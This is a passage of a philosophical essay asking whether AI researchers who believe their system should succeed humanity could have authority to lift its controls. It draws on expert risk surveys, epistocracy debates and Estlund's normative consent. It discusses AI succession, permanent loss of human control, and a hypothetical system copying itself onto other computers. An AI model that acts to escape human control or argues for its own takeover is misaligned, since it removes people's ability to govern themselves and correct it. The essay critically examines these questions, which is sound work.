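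Statements by individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of catastrophe of 99.9 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, 46 per cent from Paul Christiano and 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, all of whom work on AI or its safety. It warns that such figures often concern different outcomes or periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no period. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News for *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that the arguments for extinction "just don't really hold water".

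Experts disagree even when they are asked about the same outcome and date. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave probabilities between 60 and 80 per cent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make any estimate.

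Discussion does not always bring experts much closer to agreement either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. They shared a good deal of alarm, judging 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years, on a definition that included losses above 100 billion dollars. But when they named their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8 per cent of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

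Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts about AI to disagreement between experts and roughly half to each expert's own uncertainty. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

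There may still be experts on the danger. The Chalmers professors may be right, and if they have good reasons, they are experts whether or not their colleagues agree. But an outsider will not identify them just by counting opinions.

She could try to consider only the experts who have studied the danger most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. If this is because study reveals the danger, she should trust the safety specialists over other AI researchers. But if people who already fear the danger are more likely to study it, the specialists' greater concern is weak evidence of it. She would need some expertise of her own to judge which explanation is right.

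An outsider who can't tell who the experts are doesn't solve that problem by asking an AI model. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The 10% in its title equals the researchers' median, but the models learned from human writing and may have picked up the figure there.

### How earlier forecasts fared

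Outsiders can check a definite forecast once its date arrives, but they can't check a moral judgment this way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers with events on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did equally well.

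This counts against assuming that specialists forecast either better or worse than other people. The questions covered several subjects but extended at most three years ahead, and someone can be accurate over that period and badly wrong about what follows a handover. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes a stronger complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A prediction that everyone will die can't be confirmed in time to help anyone judge the forecaster.

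Long-range forecasts about AI have also changed a lot. In 2016, surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, Portfolio reports, that date was 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found a shift of 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which accounts for most of the change.

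People should change their forecasts when they learn something, and nobody yet knows which date was closest. But an outsider who deferred to the field in 2022 would have planned for a very different future from one who deferred a year later. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. The 2024 respondents estimated that every occupation would be automatable by 2098, 56 years later than their estimate for every task. The people who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap.

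A small group with a detailed model may forecast better or worse than a large survey. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. According to the update's title, the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress as AI systems improve AI, will probably happen in 2027 "after all". Outsiders will at least be able to check this forecast soon.

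### Agreeing about the future and disagreeing about its value

Nearly all these numbers concern what AI will do, so they are little help in judging whether succession would be good. Researchers who disagree about that can give the same answer to a survey. Two researchers might both put the chance that humanity permanently loses control at 60 per cent, though one has spent her career trying to prevent it and the other, like Moravec, thinks of the machines as our children and looks forward to it. Researchers who agree that losing control would be terrible might also give very different answers, such as 1 and 90 per cent.

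Some questions come closer to values. When AI Impacts asked its respondents what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. In a poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 29.1 per cent somewhat or extremely negative. But these answers mix values with forecasts. A researcher might want a slower pace because she expects disaster at the current one, or because she would dislike the result even if everything worked. None of these surveys included a question on whether it would be good for AI to succeed humanity if the AI turned out as its makers hoped.

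The difference matters because evidence can reduce one kind of disagreement but not the other. If tests showed beyond doubt that the researchers' system was conscious and kind, Faggella might be satisfied, but the engineer could accept every result and still think that people should govern themselves.

It is hard to show that moral philosophers judge the remaining question more reliably than others, though they seem the natural people to consult. Studies have compared ethics professors with other professors on conduct such as giving to charity, donating blood, not eating meat and calling their parents. In the best-known study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that the ethicists behaved much like their colleagues on most measures. Kogelmann doubts that such measures track morality closely, since Americans who give to charity also reduce their taxes. The studies also measure conduct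 rather than reasoning, and a philosopher who behaves no better than her colleagues may still reason very well about what a successor would have to be like.

To test her judgment directly, the researchers would need a list of correct moral answers, which they could get only by relying on somebody's moral views. They could instead check whether she contradicts herself or changes her verdict when someone rewords the case. Philosophers may well do better on such tests, since they are trained largely to draw distinctions and follow arguments. That would be a reason to want their help in a public debate, but two perfectly consistent philosophers can disagree about whether humanity should have a successor.

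### What would settle it

Outsiders could recognise experts on what AI will do partly by their record of predictions. Before a series of tests, the dozen researchers and their strongest critics could each write down what the system will do when its makers give it money, staff or control of a small power station for a limited time. People with no stake in the result would score the predictions. If the researchers won consistently across dozens of trials, the engineer would have good reason to trust their next prediction without understanding the system, just as she can trust a shoemaker without knowing how to make shoes. If the critics won, or nobody did, the researchers' two years of study would count for much less. Even a long winning record would be incomplete evidence, because people could have ended any of the trials, and the system might behave differently once they couldn't.

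For the moral question, Viehoff's remark about reflection suggests a test. People with opposed outlooks, along with anyone who claimed to judge such matters especially well, would record their opinions on a series of smaller disputes, such as whether a town should let an AI system run its courts. A year later, after hearings and some experience of the results, they would give their opinions again. If religious conservatives, successionists and trade unionists repeatedly came round to what the same few people had thought at the start, those people would have a claim to moral expertise that outsiders could recognise, and Viehoff's convergence condition could be met. If each camp came round only to its own supposed experts, the condition would fail, and further study by the researchers would not change that. The participants would have to give their second opinions before any handover, because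 afterwards the system could influence what they thought of it.

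## Whether a group chosen for its knowledge would decide better

Outsiders who can't directly recognise good judgment about succession could choose people by something easier to check, such as a degree, publications or an exam result. Mill did this when he proposed extra votes for the educated. In the opening case, the dozen researchers judge succession better than anyone else by stipulation. Anyone choosing real deciders would have to infer better judgment from what the candidates know, and that inference can fail even if knowledge improves everyone's judgment.

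### Traits that come with an education

Estlund's demographic objection to giving the educated more power is that they may share some other trait that does as much harm as their education does good. Suppose the people who seek education are more racist than others and remain so after they graduate. Giving them extra votes could then lead to worse laws, even though each of them votes better than they would have without the education.

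Estlund thinks this is also one of the best objections to the literacy tests that Southern states used before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Many people object that the tests were unfair. He adds that they led to worse decisions by keeping poor black citizens from voting. Even if the remaining voters had wanted to give everyone's interests full weight, they knew too little about those interests to do so.

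If graduates are disproportionately white, male and rich, a defender of Mill could propose giving the extra votes to a smaller group of graduates who match the population in race, sex and class. Estlund imagines a doubter who accepts this and then asks about religion. The state corrects for religion, and then for sexual orientation. The doubter then suggests that the group may still contain too many racists, which nobody could realistically test. Finally, he says only that the group might be skewed in some other way, without having a particular trait in mind. Estlund's example of a trait that nobody would think to check is sexual frustration, which might lead educated voters to loathe their own sexuality and rule like puritans.

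Estlund needs only a suspicion, because he holds that any possible qualified objection defeats a justification for power. He thinks the suspicion is neither crazy nor malicious, given how often privileged groups have ruled badly. Anyone who rejects his acceptability requirement will want to know whether the trait actually exists.

He considers the worry that rulers favour themselves to be one case of the demographic objection. If the people with extra votes were a large random sample, they would selfishly favour only a random sample of interests. But AI researchers are not a random sample. Many have careers, and some have fortunes, that depend on AI.

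Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that such correlations occur and do harm, but he points out that education may also come with traits that improve judgment. An unprejudiced minority might be more likely to go to university, or the graduates of a prejudiced majority might be less prejudiced than everyone else. He thinks it very unlikely that everything that improves judgment comes with something that cancels the improvement. He argues that if psychological surveys showed that the educated were much less biased, people who knew the results could no longer reasonably object to giving the educated more power.

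He also denies that the mere possibility of an unknown trait counts against a scheme, and he thinks past experience of such traits casts just as much doubt on equal voting. Guesses about AI researchers can go either way and are not evidence. Years of work on a difficult problem may attract unusually patient people who care about the distant future, or people who are more interested in machines than in other people.

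### Why some people know more than others

Sean Ingham and David Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend Estlund's objection to any method that selects people for observed competence. They draw an analogy with statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Likewise, knowledge might make everyone who has it more likely to vote correctly, even if they still vote worse on average than people who lack it. To find out whether this is the case, we have to ask why some people acquired the knowledge and others didn't.

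One reason a group chosen for its knowledge could decide worse is that people have unequal opportunities to get an education. Suppose that Party A has the better policies this year and that Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. Members of a racial minority distrust Party B because of that history, so most of them vote for Party A. Members of the majority don't share this distrust, so fewer of them vote for Party A, but they are more likely to have gone to university and to pass a knowledge test. The people who pass the test then vote worse than the electorate as a whole, even if none of them is prejudiced or selfish.

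Brennan answers the demographic objection by saying that voters are mostly not selfish, so his answer doesn't help him here. The minority is right for a reason that has nothing to do with Party A's policies, and the same distrust might lead it to choose wrongly at the next election. Similarly, people who have lost their jobs to automation might oppose a handover to AI out of resentment, and the handover might be a mistake for reasons that never occurred to them.

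One vote almost never changes an election, so citizens have little practical reason to study politics. Ingham and Wiens suggest that many who study it anyway enjoy having their opinions confirmed or want facts to use in arguments. Citizens without strong opinions might change their minds if they had the information, but they have no reason to get it. A knowledge test would then favour the people least willing to revise their opinions in light of what they know.

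Few people need to understand how advanced AI systems work, so those who do have usually been drawn to the subject by fascination, ambition, money, fear or the like. Any test of that understanding also selects for whatever drew them. An epistocrat could guarantee that the competent judge better by defining competence as whatever makes people judge correctly, but Ingham and Wiens point out that he would then have no usable test.

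### An example with numbers

Imagine a town of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a trait that distorts their judgment about AI, such as a strong wish for the future to be exciting. People without the trait have a 70% chance of judging a question about succession correctly, and people with it have a 40% chance. Knowledge of AI raises either chance by 10 percentage points. Of the 100 people who pass a test of that knowledge, 80 have the trait.

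Among the hundred who pass, the 80 are right with probability 0.5 and the other 20 with probability 0.8, for an average of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for the whole town. The town would therefore do better to pick a resident at random than to pick one of those who passed, even though everyone who passed judges better than he would have without the knowledge.

The result reverses if the trait is rare among those who pass:

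| People with the trait among the 100 who pass | Average for those who pass | Average for the whole town |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.785 | 0.65 |

In general, let k be what knowledge adds, d what the trait takes away, and t the share of people who pass. Let s be the share with the trait among those who pass, and q the share in the whole population. Those who pass then do better than the population on average if

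k(1 − t) > d(s − q)

In the town, that means fewer than half of those who pass can have the trait. These are averages for individuals, and groups often do better than their average member. But if the 80 people with the trait tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among the hundred won't correct them.

Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect knowledgeable people to judge better than others (though not that they judge worse), and so no reason to take epistocracy seriously as a practical proposal. This seems a little too strong. Suppose an epistocrat doesn't know which way the correlation runs, and thinks it equally likely that 40 of those who pass have the trait or that none do. Those who pass would average 0.68 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, both better than the town. So if helpful and harmful traits are equally likely, not knowing about the correlation doesn't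 cancel the benefit of knowledge. Ingham and Wiens need a reason to expect harmful traits, and their point about motives provides one. How far it applies to AI depends on what AI experts are like.

### How AI experts differ from the public

In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), American AI experts were much more enthusiastic about AI than other Americans. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes the samples as more than 5,000 members of Pew's panel of US adults and more than 1,000 US-based people who had published on AI. A news report, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), also gives the main results.

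| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

More experts than members of the public also expected to benefit personally from AI, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. But similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation of AI, so enthusiasm for the technology evidently doesn't stop experts from wanting limits on it.

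Experts also differ from the public in gender and region. Of the 272 specialists who rated AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 68 per cent were men. Among those whose region is known, 79 per cent came from North America or Europe, and only two came from Africa. Pew found notable differences between men's and women's views of AI, so a mostly male group would probably hold somewhat different views from the public even if it knew no more about AI.

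None of this shows that the experts are biased. They may be more optimistic because they know more, because optimists go into the field, because they expect to profit, or because they spend their days with other optimists. Only the first explanation supports deferring to them. The deliberative poll by Meta and Stanford offers a rough check on it. After participants learned about chatbots, optimism about AI rose by less than five percentage points among the Americans, whereas the gap between Pew's experts and the public is 39 points. If learning explained the whole gap, one might expect a larger rise. But the two surveys asked different questions, and the poll's participants studied AI for only a weekend, far less time than experts spend on it over a career.

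Experts' optimism might be correct even if it came entirely from self-selection. Showing that a group is biased requires comparing its answers with the right ones, and nobody knows the right answers about succession. Pew asked about the next twenty years, not about succession, and an expert may expect AI to be good for the country precisely because she expects people to stay in charge.

The twelve researchers also belong to a small and unusual part of the field. Only nine of the 272 risk specialists worked at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public on whether AI could have experiences, recommends studying frontier developers separately. It also recommends surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists, who may have theories of consciousness that technical researchers lack.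 On Faggella's view of a worthy successor, the knowledge of these philosophers and neuroscientists would matter at least as much as the developers'.

### Choosing people without choosing the trait

Ingham and Wiens don't object to leaving a bridge's design to engineers. Engineers may differ from other people in class or sex, but that probably doesn't affect which of two designs they think will stand up. A city can also exclude anyone who owns shares in the construction company. The same goes for leaving narrow technical questions about AI to specialists who have no stake in the answer. Whether humanity should give way is more like a political question, where people's backgrounds and attachments can easily affect their answers.

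Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection. One he favours is government by simulated oracle, in which the state surveys citizens' preferences, demographic characteristics and political knowledge, then estimates what the same population would want if everyone had a perfect score on the knowledge questions. Ingham and Wiens reply that this corrects only for characteristics the state has recorded. Whatever leads some people to know more than others of the same race, sex and income may also affect how they vote. An oracle for AI succession might attribute to everyone else the enthusiasm of people who chose to study AI.

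López-Guerra's lottery for the right to vote avoids this problem. The state draws people at random and trains them, and those who take part may vote. If everyone drawn takes part, the voters have the same traits as the population but more knowledge. In the imaginary town, a random group would average 0.74 after learning what the hundred know, compared with 0.56 for the hundred themselves. Brennan would add a test at the end of the training. Ingham and Wiens object that this brings the bias back, since ideologues may try hardest to pass. The people who write the briefing materials may also be biased. If AI laboratories trained the voters, the training could be biased even though the lottery had chosen a representative group.

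### What the people affected know

Even an unbiased group of experts may not know enough about the people whose future it decides. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* gives reasons to consult those people about their own interests. One is that people know things about their circumstances that outsiders can't easily see, such as what it is like to claim welfare from a corrupt office. Another is that a plan may fail because of how people feel about it. A doctor who doesn't know that her patient fears needles may prescribe an injection that he never comes back for.

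The article also argues that privileged people have a motive not to find out, and cites an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. In games where one player decides how much money he and another player receive, many people choose a fair result over a slightly larger payment to themselves. The experimenters then hid how the choice would affect the other player. The deciding player could find out for free by clicking a button, but most of those who chose selfishly didn't click, which let them take more money and still think of themselves as fair.

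A laboratory game is very different from a decision about humanity's future, but the experiment suggests a risk that the twelve could face even if they are sincere. They hope to be remembered for a great gift, and they might avoid interviewing people who would hate it because the interviews could spoil that hope. An exam wouldn't detect this, because people can know that others will lose something and still avoid thinking about it.

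The researchers could hold hearings without giving anyone else a vote. Mill thought people unfit to vote could still influence those who did. The article argues that people have more reason to listen to someone whose vote they may need. Officially labeling someone incompetent also makes people take her less seriously, even on subjects she understands well. Someone who fails a test about the structure of government may know a great deal about wages. Similarly, someone who can't explain how an AI system works may know better than its makers what a village would lose if one governed it.

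### A worse choice from better options

Lippert-Rasmussen gives another argument against inferring authority from knowledge, which applies even if everyone agrees on who the experts are and the experts choose perfectly. What decision-makers can achieve depends partly on who they are. People may resist a decision by experts but accept the same decision after losing a vote. So even a poor choice by the public from its options might turn out better than the experts' best choice from theirs.

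Suppose, with invented values, that a handover would be worth 80 if the public accepted it but 50 if the researchers imposed it, because of strikes and sabotage. Continued human control would be worth 60 with public support but only 45 if the researchers decreed it, since nobody would trust them afterwards. The public would then get a better result by wrongly rejecting the handover (60) than the researchers would by correctly choosing it (50).

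One could object that this rewards people for being uncooperative, since the experts' decision would work better if everyone complied. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that people may want to comply and still be unable to put as much effort into a plan they had no part in making. He claims only that experts sometimes lack authority for this reason, and accepts that rule by experts may be justified where their best option really is the best available.

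The argument is weaker against the twelve than against an ordinary government. A government needs teachers, nurses and taxpayers to carry out its plans, but a system that can run the power grid and the factories by itself may not need anyone's cooperation. As the system becomes more capable, resistance does less to limit what the researchers can achieve. They would still have to count the harm done in overcoming that resistance, and a system that treated people as well as they claim might refuse to overcome it. Lippert-Rasmussen also mentions, without relying on it here, the view that living under laws people have chosen for themselves is valuable in itself and can outweigh some loss in the quality of the laws. No amount of machine capability would make up for losing that value.

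### How to find out

To separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of being the kind of person who studies it, researchers could ask students for their views on AI and on giving up human control before they choose a subject, and again ten years later. If future AI specialists were already more enthusiastic at eighteen, much of the gap that Pew found would come from who enters the field. A randomised experiment would be better. Organisers would choose several thousand people at random, pay half of them to study AI for a year with teachers who disagree with one another, and compare both groups with working AI experts. If the trained half came to share the experts' outlook, knowledge would be a good explanation for it. If they learned the same facts as the experts and still disagreed with them, the experts would have to explain what else had persuaded them.

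The organisers could also ask all three groups for forecasts and wait for the results. If the trained lay people forecast as well as the experts, there would be little reason to prefer a self-selected group. The argument about options needs a different experiment, in which some towns vote on whether an AI system should run their clinics or schools and a panel of experts decides for the others. Where both methods led to the same decision, researchers could measure whether people cooperated more after a vote. None of these experiments would settle whether humanity should have a successor. But if the trained lay people and the experts agreed on every forecast and still disagreed on that question, the experts could no longer claim that their critics didn't understand AI.

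## Whether urgency or a duty to consent could give experts authority

In some emergencies, people have to obey whoever knows what to do, even if nobody chose that person. If deciding whether AI succeeds humanity is such an emergency, the dozen researchers might have authority over everyone else after all.

### Orders on an aeroplane

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a crash. She tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe acts wrongly and his refusal doesn't free him from her orders. If authority always required consent, Joe could escape the duty to obey her by wrongly refusing.

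Her authority depends partly on her training. Estlund can accept this without committing the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer authority from knowledge alone.

Estlund argues that Joe has a duty to obey the flight attendant even when she makes some mistakes. Suppose she makes a small one. She orders Joe to fetch bandages from an overhead compartment, and he correctly believes that it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should still fetch the bandages. This answers the objection that Joe only has to follow her while she leads well, which would be less than obeying her.

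The doctor in Viehoff's example, who talks a passenger through a resuscitation during a flight, is in a similar position. He needs no special insight into whether the patient should live, because the passenger already has a duty to try to save the patient.

In both cases somebody is in danger, the people nearby already have a duty to help, and they have only minutes to do it. Without these conditions, the same knowledge gives far less authority. If the doctor ordered the passenger to help him finish a paper on heart disease, she would be free to refuse, even though he would know just as much about hearts.

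### The garage

Estlund's name for the principle behind the flight attendant's authority is normative consent. A person is under an authority if it would have been wrong to refuse consent to it. His example in *Democratic Authority* is more ordinary. A friend who has helped you a lot lately, and who badly needs help now, asks you to clean his garage under his direction. The argument that you have to do as he says goes like this:

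1. If you agreed, you would be obliged to follow his directions in the garage.
2. Consent doesn't always count. If someone threatens to kill you unless you let him use your car, your saying yes gives him no right to take it.
3. Refusals can fail to count too, and a refusal to accept authority doesn't count if it is wrong.
4. It would be wrong to refuse your friend.
5. So you are under his authority in the garage, just as if you had agreed.

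The third step is the controversial one, and Estlund supports it mainly with examples like Joe's. He adds that your friend needn't have asked, since you lose nothing by missing the chance to refuse if your refusal would have changed nothing. This would help the researchers' case, because they have asked nobody.

But Estlund says that normative consent obliges you to help without permitting anyone to coerce you, so your friend can't drag you to the garage. In other matters, even a wrongful refusal can be binding. If you won't lend your idle car to someone who has often lent you his, you may be behaving badly, but he still may not take it. Estlund admits in the 2005 essay that he doesn't know exactly when a wrongful refusal stops being binding, though he thinks that a roommate who never lets you play your stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it.

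### The researchers' best version

A defender of the researchers could adapt the argument:

1. The decision about succession is urgent and extremely important, and everyone has a duty to help get it right.
2. Getting it right takes coordinated action, and the researchers are best placed to direct it.
3. Anyone they asked to accept their direction would therefore be wrong to refuse.
4. A wrongful refusal of authority doesn't count, and neither does the lack of an opportunity to refuse.
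5. So everyone already has a duty to obey the researchers.

Opponents should take this seriously, because it seems to avoid Estlund's main objection to experts. As Viehoff notes, authority based on normative consent need not meet the acceptability requirement. Joe presumably couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that a reasonable person might doubt the flight attendant's training.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. People clearly have some duty to help prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that they have a duty to help bring about something better than what they have. Estlund makes a similar point about religion. Even if your religion is the true one and a temple to your god would have great objective value, other people have no duty to obey your orders to help build it. Someone drowning at sea, by contrast, has a claim on whoever can help.

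Sutton and Faggella mostly argue for succession as one might argue for building a temple. They promise a great stage in cosmic history or a brighter flame of consciousness, and the loss if nobody builds the successor is the absence of something wonderful. Building it wouldn't become a rescue if the successor were more wonderful. Even if the researchers are right about its value, as the opening case assumes, the engineer at the power company may have no duty to help them.

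A successionist could reply that the system is conscious and suffers under its controls. If so, people might well owe it something, but they could free it from suffering without giving it authority over people or control of the power grid.

The doctor's authority also depended on the passenger already having a duty to pursue the goal. An order to accept succession would decide the goal as well as the means. Viehoff suggests that a government's chief scientist might have authority more like the doctor's if citizens had a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of an infectious disease and obeying her were the best way to do so. The researchers could have similar authority over technical matters if a legislature had already set the goal, but that goal might be to keep AI under human control.

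### A duty that permits nothing

Even if the argument worked, it would prove less than the researchers need. Estlund wrote in a 2011 reply to his critics that "normative consent permits nothing". On that view, the engineer would have a duty to throw the switches when the researchers told her to, but they would gain no right to lock her out of the control room. They would also gain no right to lift the controls themselves, which would require permission rather than anyone's obedience.

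Even if everyone at the power companies, banks and armies did as they were told, so that nobody needed to use force, they would be helping to place others under the system's rule. A duty to obey wouldn't by itself justify that, just as Joe's duty to obey the flight attendant doesn't by itself permit him to lock another passenger in the lavatory when she tells him to.

Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that theories of this kind can't claim enough of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. In one of his cases, which Estlund quotes, a wealthy man holding a five-dollar bill walks past a destitute man, who asks for it to buy food. The wealthy man very wrongly refuses. If wrongful refusals don't count, it seems we should treat the money as already given, which is absurd.

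Estlund agrees that it is absurd. He replies that a gift would permit the poor man to do things to the rich one, such as guarding the money against him, whereas normative consent only puts people under a duty to obey. This is a good defence of the theory, but it means the theory can't support the researchers' plan. Even if humanity ought to entrust its future to their system and wrongly refuses, the researchers, like the poor man, can't proceed as if they had been given what they were refused.

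Edmundson also describes George "Foghorn" Wilson, a man with a booming voice who starts giving orders after a plane crash. People should follow him because everyone can hear him, but he doesn't seem to have any authority. Estlund replies that Foghorn stops being the leader as soon as he points people in the wrong direction, whereas authority survives moderate mistakes. He concedes that he can't fully explain the difference. Controlling the passwords might make the researchers useful to follow, much as a loud voice does for Foghorn.

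Estlund also discusses a tyrant's petulant child, whose father will harm the people if they disobey the child. The people ought to obey the child, though the child has no authority over them. If the researchers' system would punish disobedience, people might have to obey it for the same reason.

### Experts or voters

Estlund developed normative consent to support democracy. Without any public system of criminal justice, he argues, the world would have a humanitarian problem on the scale of poverty, and everyone would have to help solve it. Part of the solution is for people to commit to obeying their local courts, so refusing to do so would be wrong. He then argues in the same way that people have a duty to accept the authority of a democracy that makes reasonably good decisions.

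Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, uses this against him. If the duty to consent comes from the need to solve a problem, people ought to consent to whichever procedure solves it best, and that may be a form of epistocracy. Hall also doubts that emergencies create any duty to accept authority. He thinks people only have to complete the urgent task efficiently, which may mean following someone's lead.

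Estlund's earlier work contains a reply to each point. He uses the order about the bandages to argue that Joe owes more than a willingness to follow good leadership. He also conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would be seen as better at producing just laws from every qualified point of view. If he is right, a person could refuse epistocracy, or rule by experts, without doing wrong.

This second reply brings back the objection the researchers seemed to have avoided. They may not have to satisfy the acceptability requirement directly, but they must show that refusing them would be wrong. That is hard when the person refusing has sensible doubts, no way to check the researchers' reasoning, and a workable alternative. Joe's doubts matter less because he can't wait for a better leader.

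Hall would answer by excluding clearly ignorant people instead of promoting experts, and he believes that no one with a qualified point of view could object to this. Perhaps he is right if the exclusion covers only people whose ignorance no sensible person would dispute, but millions of voters would then remain. To leave only the twelve researchers, Hall would have to exclude the engineer and nearly everyone like her, and many sensible people would object to that.

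### Whether there is time to ask

The researchers have spent two years testing their system and could have used part of that time to ask other people about it. They might say that every further year of human control means losing a year of something better.

Even on the assumptions of those who argue for urgency, delay would lose very little. Suppose the system would improve the next million years, with the benefit spread evenly over them. Ten years of hearings and votes would lose a hundred-thousandth of that benefit. If a mistaken handover would lose as much as a good one would gain, the hearings are worth holding if they reduce the chance of a mistaken handover by more than 0.001 percentage points. If the future is longer, ten years is a smaller share of it, and the case for haste is weaker.

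Delay does much harm only if the opportunity might disappear. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance that a rival releases something worse and ruins everything, the chance over ten years is nearly 10 per cent. The hearings might need about the same chance of preventing a mistake to justify the wait. So nearly all the urgency comes from the race between developers, and slowing the race would reduce it.

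On 28 July 2026, many people inside the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for a way to slow AI down. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Simon Willison, who gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever among them.

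They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes their reason, that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. He stresses that they want mechanisms for later use, not a slower pace now.

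The letter is a problem for the argument that those who understand AI best should decide because there is no time to consult others. Over a thousand of the people closest to the technology want to be able to make time, and they have asked a government for help. This doesn't mean that they would oppose succession, or that colleagues who didn't sign disagree with them.

The signatories also say that the tools don't exist yet, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among the people building AI that no single lab can risk slowing down by itself. This competition gives the researchers a reason to keep up with their rivals, which they can do without handing control to the system they have built, though they could also take it as proof that time is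 short.

They might add that public institutions are too slow to be worth asking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years, AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Governments can act quickly when they want to stop something. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged its capabilities similar. Those decisions were much simpler than one about succession, but an emergency usually calls for stopping something.

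### Stopping a disaster and handing over the future

Suppose the researchers' system starts copying itself onto other computers, and they phone the engineer to tell her to cut the power to a data centre. She can't check what they say, and in ten minutes it will be too late. She would be wrong to refuse, because she already has a duty to help prevent a disaster and they know which building matters. If they also name a second building, she should probably cut the power there too, even if it turns out to be harmless, just as Joe should fetch the bandages. In this case the researchers do have authority, partly because of what they know.

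Normative consent doesn't give anyone permission to act, so it doesn't settle whether the researchers may also override her switch if she refuses. Necessity could permit it. Edmundson allows that the destitute man might be justified in taking the five dollars by force if his circumstances were dire enough. That would justify buying food with the money, but not moving into the rich man's house. Similarly, an emergency might permit the researchers to cut off the power, but only for as long as the danger lasted.

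The hardest case is one in which handing over control to an AI is the only way to save people. Suppose a rival's system will kill everyone next week, and the researchers can stop it only by lifting the controls on their own system. People already have a duty to prevent those deaths, so if the researchers are right about the facts, the engineer may have to help them. But the danger justifies only the power needed to stop the rival's system. If the controls can be restored afterwards, the researchers must restore them.

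Perhaps they can't. People might reasonably prefer a permanent ruler to death next week, and it would be hard to blame researchers for making that choice on their behalf if there were no other. (Permanence is a problem for any way of authorising a handover.) But the threat from the rival would then be the researchers' only justification, and their belief that AI should succeed humanity would add nothing to it. In the opening case there is no rival, and the researchers want to lift the controls because they think the system would do better than people.

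### Rehearsing the emergency

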